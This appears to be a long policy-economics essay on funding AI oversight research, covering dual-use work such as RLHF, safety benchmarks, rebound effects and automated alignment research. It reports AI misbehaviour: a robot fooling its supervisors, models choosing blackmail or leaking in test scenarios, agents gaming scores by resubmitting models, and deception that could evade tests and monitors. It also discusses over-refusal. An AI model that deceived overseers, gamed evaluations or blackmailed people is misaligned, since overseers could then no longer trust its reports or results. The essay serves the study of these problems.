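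Large developers have had trouble buying enough insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of coverage for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle possible claims. A developer that insures itself keeps the full benefit of preventing an accident whose damages it could pay, but no outside insurer checks its safeguards.

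There is no public evidence yet that AI insurance premiums fall when a customer has better oversight. Insurers that audit a system before covering it could offer such discounts, though the risk of being refused cover may matter more than a discount. But AI insurers have few past claims to calculate from when estimating how much a monitor reduces losses.

Cyber insurance had the same problem. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (Romanosky et al., 2019) reviewed more than 200 American insurance filings and found that many insurers charged a flat rate or based premiums on basic facts such as a customer's revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted premiums for security practices. After heavy losses from ransomware around 2020, many insurers started refusing customers that lacked basic protections such as two-step login. AI insurers may likewise start requiring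 protections only after they have lost money.

Even an insurer that priced oversight perfectly would reward it only for reducing losses up to the policy limit. If a developer had $300 million of cover and a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of a disaster, the fair premium for that disaster would be $300,000 a year. A monitor that halved the risk would cut the premium by at most $150,000 a year, even if it prevented $500 million of expected harm.

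## When the same research improves safety and capability

Dual-use research improves both the safety and the capability of AI systems, so it does not fit neatly into either of the two sectors in the climate model of directed technical change.

Suppose a grant moves 100 researchers from automation to oversight, and 40% of what they achieve also helps automation. Automation then loses the equivalent of 60 researchers, not 100. If the grant instead pays for 100 new oversight researchers, automation gains the equivalent of 40. Nobody has measured the real percentage, but it was probably high for at least one well-known method.

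### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning depends on rewards, so somebody has to define what a good result is. This is easy for a game with a score but hard for a task like cleaning a table. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that learns the goal from people's choices. Researchers now call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

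A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices using the formula

probability that people prefer clip 1 = e^(R₁)/(e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards it assigns to the two clips. If clip 1's total is higher by 1, the predicted probability is 73%. The system then practises earning as much predicted reward as it can, while people judge new clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

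Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind gave two reasons for their work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They worried that AI systems would pursue goals that differ from ours, and they expected the method to make reinforcement learning useful for many more tasks. OpenAI presented the method as a step towards safe AI and as typical of its safety team's work. In 2017, an official could have made an honest case for classifying RLHF as either safety research or capability research.

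RLHF made human supervision much cheaper, but it also created a safety problem by rewarding systems for fooling their supervisors. OpenAI reported that a robot trained to grasp objects had learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

OpenAI later used RLHF to train language models, including ChatGPT. Researchers disagree about how much it contributed to ChatGPT's success. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, an online essay defending that research, one commenter gave RLHF most of the credit and guessed that ChatGPT had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Others thought that training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well, or that people mainly liked having a free and convenient chat window.

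The same commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. A defender of the research estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by only one to four weeks. All these figures are guesses. The commenter replied that money aimed directly at advanced AI speeds it up more than other AI investment does.

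Defenders also argued that others would soon have developed RLHF. If so, its inventors deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for making it safer. Their work would then have mattered only by making the method available earlier, which could be good or bad.

### Interpretability and evaluation

Newer oversight tools can also serve both safety and capability. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers use knowledge of a model's internal workings to edit what it knows, steer its behaviour and monitor it. An engineer could use steering to make a model less deceptive or to make it sell better. Goodfire advertises a cut in hallucinations, which would make a model both more trustworthy and more valuable.

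Evaluation can also help with product development. Internal tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which kept a poorly controlled model off the market, and they probably also showed engineers what to fix before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra.

A test designed for oversight research can also be used to measure capability. GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, was meant to help researchers study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it as half of its measure of capability.

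### How far safety scores track capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety tests measure anything that ordinary capability tests miss. They combined 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in results among 26 chat models. For each safety test, they then correlated the models' ranking on that test with their ranking by capability. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

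| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in oversight research) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| GPQA | Answers hard science questions | 0.78 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists tricks that aim to get around its safeguards | −0.31 |
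| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, cybersecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

Scores on around half of the safety tests correlated strongly with capability, so a developer could raise them just by training a larger model. On some other tests, more capable models did worse.

Ren and colleagues compare these figures with the average correlation between two capability tests, which was 0.68. That comparison slightly overstates the overlap, because a combined score averages out the quirks of individual tests and so tends to correlate better with each test than the tests do with one another. A correlation across models also can't show what a particular research method does. Larger models answer more GPQA questions correctly, but an experiment on whether non-experts can supervise those answers is still oversight research.

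Later work confirms part of the finding. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) analysed 48 tests on 53 models. Results on ethics and bias tests were more closely related to capability than to each other. In one example from BBQ, a widely used bias test, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to results on reasoning tests than to results on other bias tests, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

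In tests of refusal, however, models that were better at refusing harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This is an example of the safety tax, since customers get less for their money when a model refuses their reasonable requests.

Capability is also a poor guide to how models behave when they can take actions. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safe behaviour and a popular ranking of general ability. Wang and colleagues tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44, but among 40 models the correlation was only −0.16. Wang and colleagues call their work exploratory, and the estimates are so uncertain that the two correlations may not differ.

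The differences between individual models were much clearer. Blackmail or leaking made up 85% of Mistral-Large's decisions and 1% of o3-mini's. Models from different developers also differed in safety even when their capability scores were similar, which suggests that developers' choices have a large effect.

Ren and colleagues had suggested that capability might correlate with scores on tests of moral knowledge but not on tests of behaviour. The later results mostly fit this distinction. A more capable model is better at recognizing the right answer, but it won't necessarily act on it.

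### What a general subsidy would pay for

A government that subsidizes all safety research would fund work that varies widely in commercial value. Developers would do much of the dual-use research without a subsidy, because it improves their products. Research that lowers the safety tax (the added expense or lost performance from making a system safer) is less profitable but still useful to them. For example, a better refusal method could block dangerous requests without annoying ordinary customers. Some research only protects people who aren't customers.

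Suppose a developer is considering three projects that cost $10 million each, and the government offers to pay 30% of the cost.

| Project | Value to the developer | Without the subsidy | With the subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to follow instructions more reliably (dual-use) | $14 million | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Halve the computing cost of a monitor (lowers the safety tax) | $8 million | Dropped | Goes ahead |
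| Detect agents that attack strangers' computers (only protects others) | $1 million | Dropped | Dropped |

The government spends $6 million and gets only one extra project, because half of the money goes to work that the developer would have done anyway. The project that most needs public support still doesn't happen.

The subsidy can also speed up automation. If another dual-use project were worth $9 million to the developer, the subsidy would make it profitable, and the model would become more capable as well as safer. That might be worthwhile if the project improved safety much more than capability, but the government would have to measure both effects to know.

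Developers would therefore want to claim as much dual-use research as possible. It is already profitable, much of it is under way, and it often comes with rising safety scores. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present capability improvements as safety progress. They describe researchers who frame capability work as safety work to win grants, and companies that report safety scores to look responsible. They also think people tend to accept work as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. They don't estimate how common any of this is.

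One of their examples is BBQ, a bias benchmark. It includes questions with clear answers as a comparison for the ambiguous ones, not as a measure of bias. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the clear questions as evidence of safety. Those results had a correlation of 0.77 with capability.

Relabelling can be honest. RLHF's inventors seem to have sincerely believed that it would make AI safer, so they could have claimed a safety subsidy in good faith. An auditor looking for false statements would have found none, even though the same work helped create a very successful product.

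### How a funder could find purely protective research

A funder can start by measuring an existing model's safety and capability before and after applying a proposed method. If safety improves by 10 points and capability by 8, the developer probably has enough reason to pay for the method without a grant. The case for a grant is stronger if only safety improves.

Funders who reward whole models need to allow for progress that would have happened anyway. Suppose models at a developer's old level of capability usually score 60 on a safety test, and those at its new level usually score 72. If the developer's score rises from 60 to 75, only 3 of the 15 points exceed what its added capability would predict. Ren and colleagues recommend that creators of safety tests report how closely their tests track capability, which would make this calculation possible.

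The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of test. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the answers to which it assigns 70% confidence. Ren and colleagues found that one common measure of calibration, the Brier score, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models. Another, which measures only the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of 0.20. A funder who paid for better Brier scores would mostly be paying for more accurate models.

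A low correlation with capability isn't enough to show that a test measures safety, because random numbers would have one too. Some safety tests are also easy to beat. R-Judge asks a model to decide whether records of AI agents' actions are safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be useless as a monitor, but Wang and colleagues point out that it would get a headline score of 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models they tested.

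Many tests also resemble a short chat more than an agent's work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) found that 143 of the safety tests it reviewed, or 68%, use a single exchange with the model. A model could do well on these tests and still break into a server three hours into a long task.

The form of a test can also affect its results. Desai and colleagues found that two tests gave more similar rankings if both used an AI model to grade answers, whether or not they were meant to measure the same thing. A funder should therefore ask for improvement on several kinds of test before concluding that a method makes models safer.

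Even a perfect safety test wouldn't show whether anyone would pay for the improvement it measured. Resistance to jailbreaks, for example, has little to do with capability, but a bank might pay for it to stop people from tricking its chatbot. A funder therefore also has to ask who would be harmed if the tool failed, since a tool that mainly protects people other than its buyer is more likely to need a grant.

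A funder could also look for ideas that developers have turned down, though some will have been bad. Asking developers how much a project is worth to them won't work if a low answer brings in more money. A better approach might be to pay only if the developer shares the results with its competitors. A developer that expected a commercial advantage from the research would be less willing to accept that condition. The filter would be imperfect, because companies already publish some research that helps their rivals.

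### When better oversight leads to more automation

If a company limits its use of AI because of the risk, a good oversight tool will lead the company to use AI more. Total risk can then rise even though each use is safer.

Suppose companies run 1,000 AI agents, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in a year. They can expect one accident a year. If a new monitor halves the risk per agent and companies respond by running 3,000 agents, they can expect 1.5 accidents a year.

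Economists call this a rebound effect and have long studied it in energy use, where a more efficient car makes driving cheaper and encourages people to drive more. The monitor in the example reduces total risk only if the number of agents less than doubles. A monitor that removed 90% of the risk per agent would reduce total risk as long as the number of agents grew less than tenfold, so very effective tools are much less likely to increase it.

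The monitor can still be worthwhile even if it leads to more accidents, because the extra agents also do useful work. If an accident costs $100 million, the extra half an accident a year costs $50 million. The 2,000 additional agents would justify that cost if each produced more than $25,000 a year in benefits after other costs. This reasoning is much less convincing for accidents so severe that ordinary benefits could never make up for them.

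The size of the rebound also depends on whom the tool protects. Companies use more AI when their own risk falls, but they have little reason to do so when only other people become safer. In the table, deployments triple whenever a tool halves the buyer's risk, and a value of 1 represents the level before the tool was introduced.

| What the tool does | Risk to outsiders per deployment | Number of deployments | Total risk to outsiders |
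|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk to buyers and outsiders | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Halves the risk to buyers only | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Halves the risk to outsiders only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The tools that companies are most willing to buy can be the worst for everyone else. A tool that stops a chatbot from giving wrong answers could persuade many more companies to use AI agents without making those agents less likely to attack a stranger's computer. Purely protective tools lead to little extra use of AI, which is another reason for funders to favour them.

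Some evidence, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, suggests that poor oversight holds back the use of AI. The software company that turned to AI reviewers as its code changes multiplied is a less clear case. It had ordered its engineers to produce more, so it might have accepted many more changes even without AI reviewers.

This uncertainty matters for the main reply to the rebound argument, which is that companies will use more AI whether or not oversight improves. If the number of agents in the example would have tripled anyway, the monitor halves expected accidents from 3 a year to 1.5. If the number would only have doubled without the monitor, the monitor still reduces expected accidents from 2 a year to 1.5. It increases expected accidents only if the number of agents would otherwise have risen by less than 50%.

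A developer deciding whether to share a safety tool with its competitors should consider how much they would expand without it. When models are quickly getting cheaper and more capable, competitors may well expand enough anyway to make sharing worthwhile. The case for sharing is weaker if they are holding back a dangerous product mainly because they can't control it. A tool that made the product just safe enough to sell could do more harm than good, unless the tool was very effective or came with a limit on how widely competitors could use the product.

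## When AI systems do the research

The climate model of directed technical change has a fixed number of scientists, but an AI developer with enough computing power can make up for a shortage of people by running more copies of an AI researcher. Oversight and capabilities work then compete for computing power, which is fixed at least until another data centre opens, because a chip that is testing a monitor can't train a more capable agent at the same time.

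Developers still need people for work that AI systems can't check for themselves, such as deciding what a safe model would do, building tests for it, and judging the results that the tests miss. A subsidy for oversight research will achieve the most if it pays for the scarcest input.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic rates its research tasks on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large chunks of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI "leads", which means it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that by August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

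Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based these ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. There is no standard method for such ratings, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The figure is also a poor measure of speed. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people took as long as before to do the rest, research would speed up by only about 35%.

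OpenAI announced in September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks, each worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, under human direction. Its next goal is a model that can advance research on both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

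The best independent check so far, by METR, covers only Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though this estimate is also very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

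Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also warned that its measure may exaggerate real progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave those answers little weight, and in May it had already judged a staff survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports to be weak evidence (METR, 2026).

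AI progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports an earlier acceleration of about 90%, starting in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

### What a salary grant would add

Researchers disagree about how much research would speed up if people worked faster but had no more computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses an Anthropic estimate which implies that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double overall progress, but gives five times as fast as its own guess. Even if the lower figure is right, something other than staff time limits research, most likely computing power.

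Suppose progress doubles when staff time and computing power both double, following the formula

progress = (staff time)^w × (computing power)^(1 − w)

The 40-fold estimate makes w about 0.19, and the five-fold estimate makes it about 0.43.

| Speed-up of staff needed to double progress | Effect of 10% more staff time | Effect of 10% more computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 40 times | +1.8% | +8.0% |
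| 5 times | +4.2% | +5.6% |

The table probably overstates the value of salary grants, because ten people working in parallel can't always match one person working ten times as fast. On the other hand, 10% more computing power may cost far more than 10% more staff. A funder that doesn't know whether a team needs staff or computing power could let the team spend the grant on either.

Salary grants seem least worthwhile when they pay people for work that AI agents can do. In one Anthropic experiment, running an AI agent as a researcher cost about $4 an hour, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. At those rates, a $300,000 grant would buy 2,000 hours of human work or 75,000 hours of AI work, not counting the cost of chips for the experiments.

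In his newsletter, Clark relays an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that demand from AI systems could raise the price of computing more than tenfold. A $1 million grant would then buy less than a tenth as many experiments, while a promise of a fixed number of chip hours would cover as many as before.

### How a developer would divide its computing power

A developer that wants the most value from its chips will divide them so that the last hour spent on oversight is worth as much to it as the last hour spent on automation. If research results grow with the square root of computing power, this rule gives

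oversight computing/automation computing = (value of oversight results/value of automation results)²

"Value" here means what the results would be worth to the developer if both kinds of research had the same computing power. If oversight results are worth a quarter as much as automation results, oversight gets a sixteenth as much computing power, or about 6% of the total. If customers or courts made oversight twice as valuable to the developer, its share would rise to 20%. Halving the price of computing for oversight would have the same effect, provided the developer didn't relabel other work as oversight.

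Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to Raj. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic counted alignment, interpretability and evaluation. The figure matches the example by coincidence and doesn't show that Anthropic values safety a quarter as much as capability. Anthropic calls its estimate conservative and notes that some safety research needs a lot of human time but little computing. The figure would be more useful if other developers published theirs and Anthropic repeated the measurement.

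### Automated research on ten alignment failures

Agents can already do some oversight research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the task of reducing ten faults, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs), in small open models.

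Five agents worked on each fault. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and received a score based on three to five public tests. It could repeat this for up to 48 hours and see what the other agents had tried. The agents never saw the test questions and couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

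In Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents reduced all ten faults, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The best methods also worked on a test the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues gave 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety, up to eight hours each to propose methods. The researchers' 30 ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

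On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average and the human proposals closed 20%. These figures overstate the agents' lead because they compare the best method from each AI search with the average human proposal. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method for deception did only 20% better than the best human one.

The contest also favoured the agents. People couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, while each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and don't treat the contest as a direct comparison. Stronger researchers at a leading developer, given more time, might also have done better than the people who took part.

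Running five agents for 48 hours at $4 an hour each costs $960, excluding chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time costs $1,200.

Agents that started from a researcher's proposal did no better than agents that chose their own direction. Good tests mattered more than human research ideas, since agents that worked on a single test found methods that didn't generalize. People had chosen and validated the tests.

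Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping for a luckier score. These agents weren't trying hard to hide what they did, and the monitor might miss one that tried harder.

In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for those who hope to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. But the result covers only the ten chosen faults, and nobody has tested whether the improvements persist after further reinforcement learning. Anthropic has published the code for its research agents, so outsiders can try to repeat the main results.

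### Why capability research may speed up more

An agent can try hundreds of ideas in a weekend if a computer can score each one. Safety is harder to score, partly because a model may hide its misbehaviour. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* argues that safety research may therefore speed up less than capability research.

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole process becomes when only part of it speeds up. Suppose AI agents work ten times as fast as people on tasks they can check, and that these tasks make up 90% of capability research but only 60% of oversight research.

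| Research | Share agents can do | Speed of agents | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 90% | 10 times | 5.3 times |
| Oversight | 60% | 10 times | 2.2 times |
| Oversight with faster agents | 60% | 20 times | 2.3 times |
| Oversight with better tests | 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times |

The shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Making the agents twice as fast hardly helps oversight, because people still have to do the other 40% of the work. Tests that let agents do half of that remaining work help much more. A salary grant could still be valuable if it paid people to build those tests or to judge what agents can't.

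Tests for the most worrying failures will be expensive. Chen and colleagues note that some faults may appear only after an agent has worked for days. A three-day experiment on one chip uses 144 times as much computing as a half-hour one, so the same budget pays for one attempt instead of 144.

The counterargument is that AI can improve the tests too. *Can we safely automate alignment research* expects automated researchers to do a huge amount of experimental work on scalable oversight, making models more transparent, and detecting models that scheme against their developers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that agents outperformed people at finding ways to train a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. That task is closer to the central problem of supervising superhuman systems than most of the ten faults are.

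People disagree about whether AI agents' success on research problems with a clear score will carry over to problems that people can't mark. If the agents doing the research are deceptive, they might build tests that miss their own kind of deception.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests ways to compare how much AI speeds up safety research and capabilities research. A developer could ask its safety staff and its model-training staff how much AI speeds up their work, or test agents on both kinds of research. The paper also suggests instructing an agent to sabotage an experiment to test whether the developer's safeguards detect it. Anthropic's figure of 26% combines safety and capabilities research, so it can't be used to compare them.

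### How the safety tax changes

Automation can make safety work faster but a bigger handicap in a race, because it can speed up capability work even more. Suppose a developer now spends 12 months making a model more capable and then three months making it safe. With the speed-ups in the first two rows of the table, capability work takes 2.3 months and safety work takes 1.4, so safety's share of the total time rises from 20% to about 38%.

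Safety work now delays the careful developer by 1.4 months instead of three, but in that time a rival that skips it makes as much progress as it used to make in seven months. Measured by how far the careful developer falls behind, the safety tax has more than doubled. Better tests would reduce the loss to about 4.4 months of progress at the old pace, still more than the original three.

The tax could fall if automated safety work turns out to be much easier than this. The method that Sonnet 5 found used about 2,400 training examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published training programmes for open models use. A developer loses very little time by adopting such a small fix.

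Cheap AI labour also gives developers a reason to delay studies. If a study costs $1 million today and will cost $100,000 next year, a developer that doesn't need the answer until next year will wait. This is sensible for studies that agents can run and check alone, but riskier for tests of rare failures, because people have to design those tests before agents can start.

### Laws and grants that take years

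If METR is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two. Illinois's audit law will take effect about 18 months after the governor signed it. At the current rate, Anthropic would make as much progress in that time as it used to make in three years. OpenAI aims to have its automated researcher about two months after the audits begin. If oversight research responded to incentives as slowly as energy research did, most of the response would come after that date.

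A law can influence research before it takes effect, as emissions standards did in the car industry, but only if companies can tell what it will require. That is difficult when tests go out of date quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that models reach top scores within months on tests meant to challenge them for years.

Governments also learn about AI progress late. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* says that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Even published reports can mislead. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report in August understated how fast its research was accelerating, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Experts can be wrong too. Ryan Greenblatt had expected research to speed up by only 15% to 30% in 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating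 Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The incentives most likely to work in time are those that change what a developer's executives expect this year. Developers moved staff and stopped training runs within weeks of the 2026 break-ins, so they can reassign computing power quickly when they want to. Liability law and the European Union's enforcement powers already apply. A funder could also give outside researchers computing time or access to models within weeks, and a search like the one Chen and colleagues ran takes two days.

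New laws would keep up with the industry better if their requirements grew with it. They could require developers to devote a minimum share of their computing power to oversight, rather than a fixed sum of money that matters less as developers buy more chips. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that forecast. If progress slows, the slower policies will have more time to work.

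### Agreement among a few developers

A government trying to influence thousands of carmakers and power companies would naturally do it by changing prices. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a government could try to bring them together instead. Stanford HAI put six companies in the top tier in March 2026, using a rating based on people's votes between two models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI, all within 22 points. Alibaba had 1,449 and DeepSeek 1,424.

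Developers could agree on how to divide computing power between automation and oversight. If every developer raised oversight's share from 6% to 20%, each would have about 15% less computing power for automation. If results grow with the square root of computing power, automation results would fall by about 8% and oversight results would rise by about 83%. No developer would fall behind another by taking part. Anthropic expects that the figures in its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* would change if developers coordinated on the pace of progress.

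Such a deal is easier to negotiate when there are few developers, but they would still be tempted to break it. Going by the ratings, people would choose Anthropic's answers over OpenAI's only about 53% of the time, so a small advantage gained by cheating could change the ranking. An agreement among the four American companies would also leave out Alibaba and DeepSeek, whose models were not far behind. DeepSeek's answers would win about 39% of comparisons with Anthropic's.

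The companies would need a way to check on one another without revealing their methods. When Anthropic redacted METR's report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that publishing what drove the acceleration would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Outside evaluators could see the records and publish only whether a company had kept to its share. This would require agreement on what counts as oversight research, which is difficult because so much of it also improves capability.

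Governments would probably also have to be involved, since competition law can treat a joint slowdown by rivals as a cartel. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees of leading developers have asked the United States to help them pace AI progress. But President Trump rejected new rules in September, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Without government support, each developer could still publish how it divides its computing power, which would at least show the others whether they were alone in devoting more of theirs to oversight.
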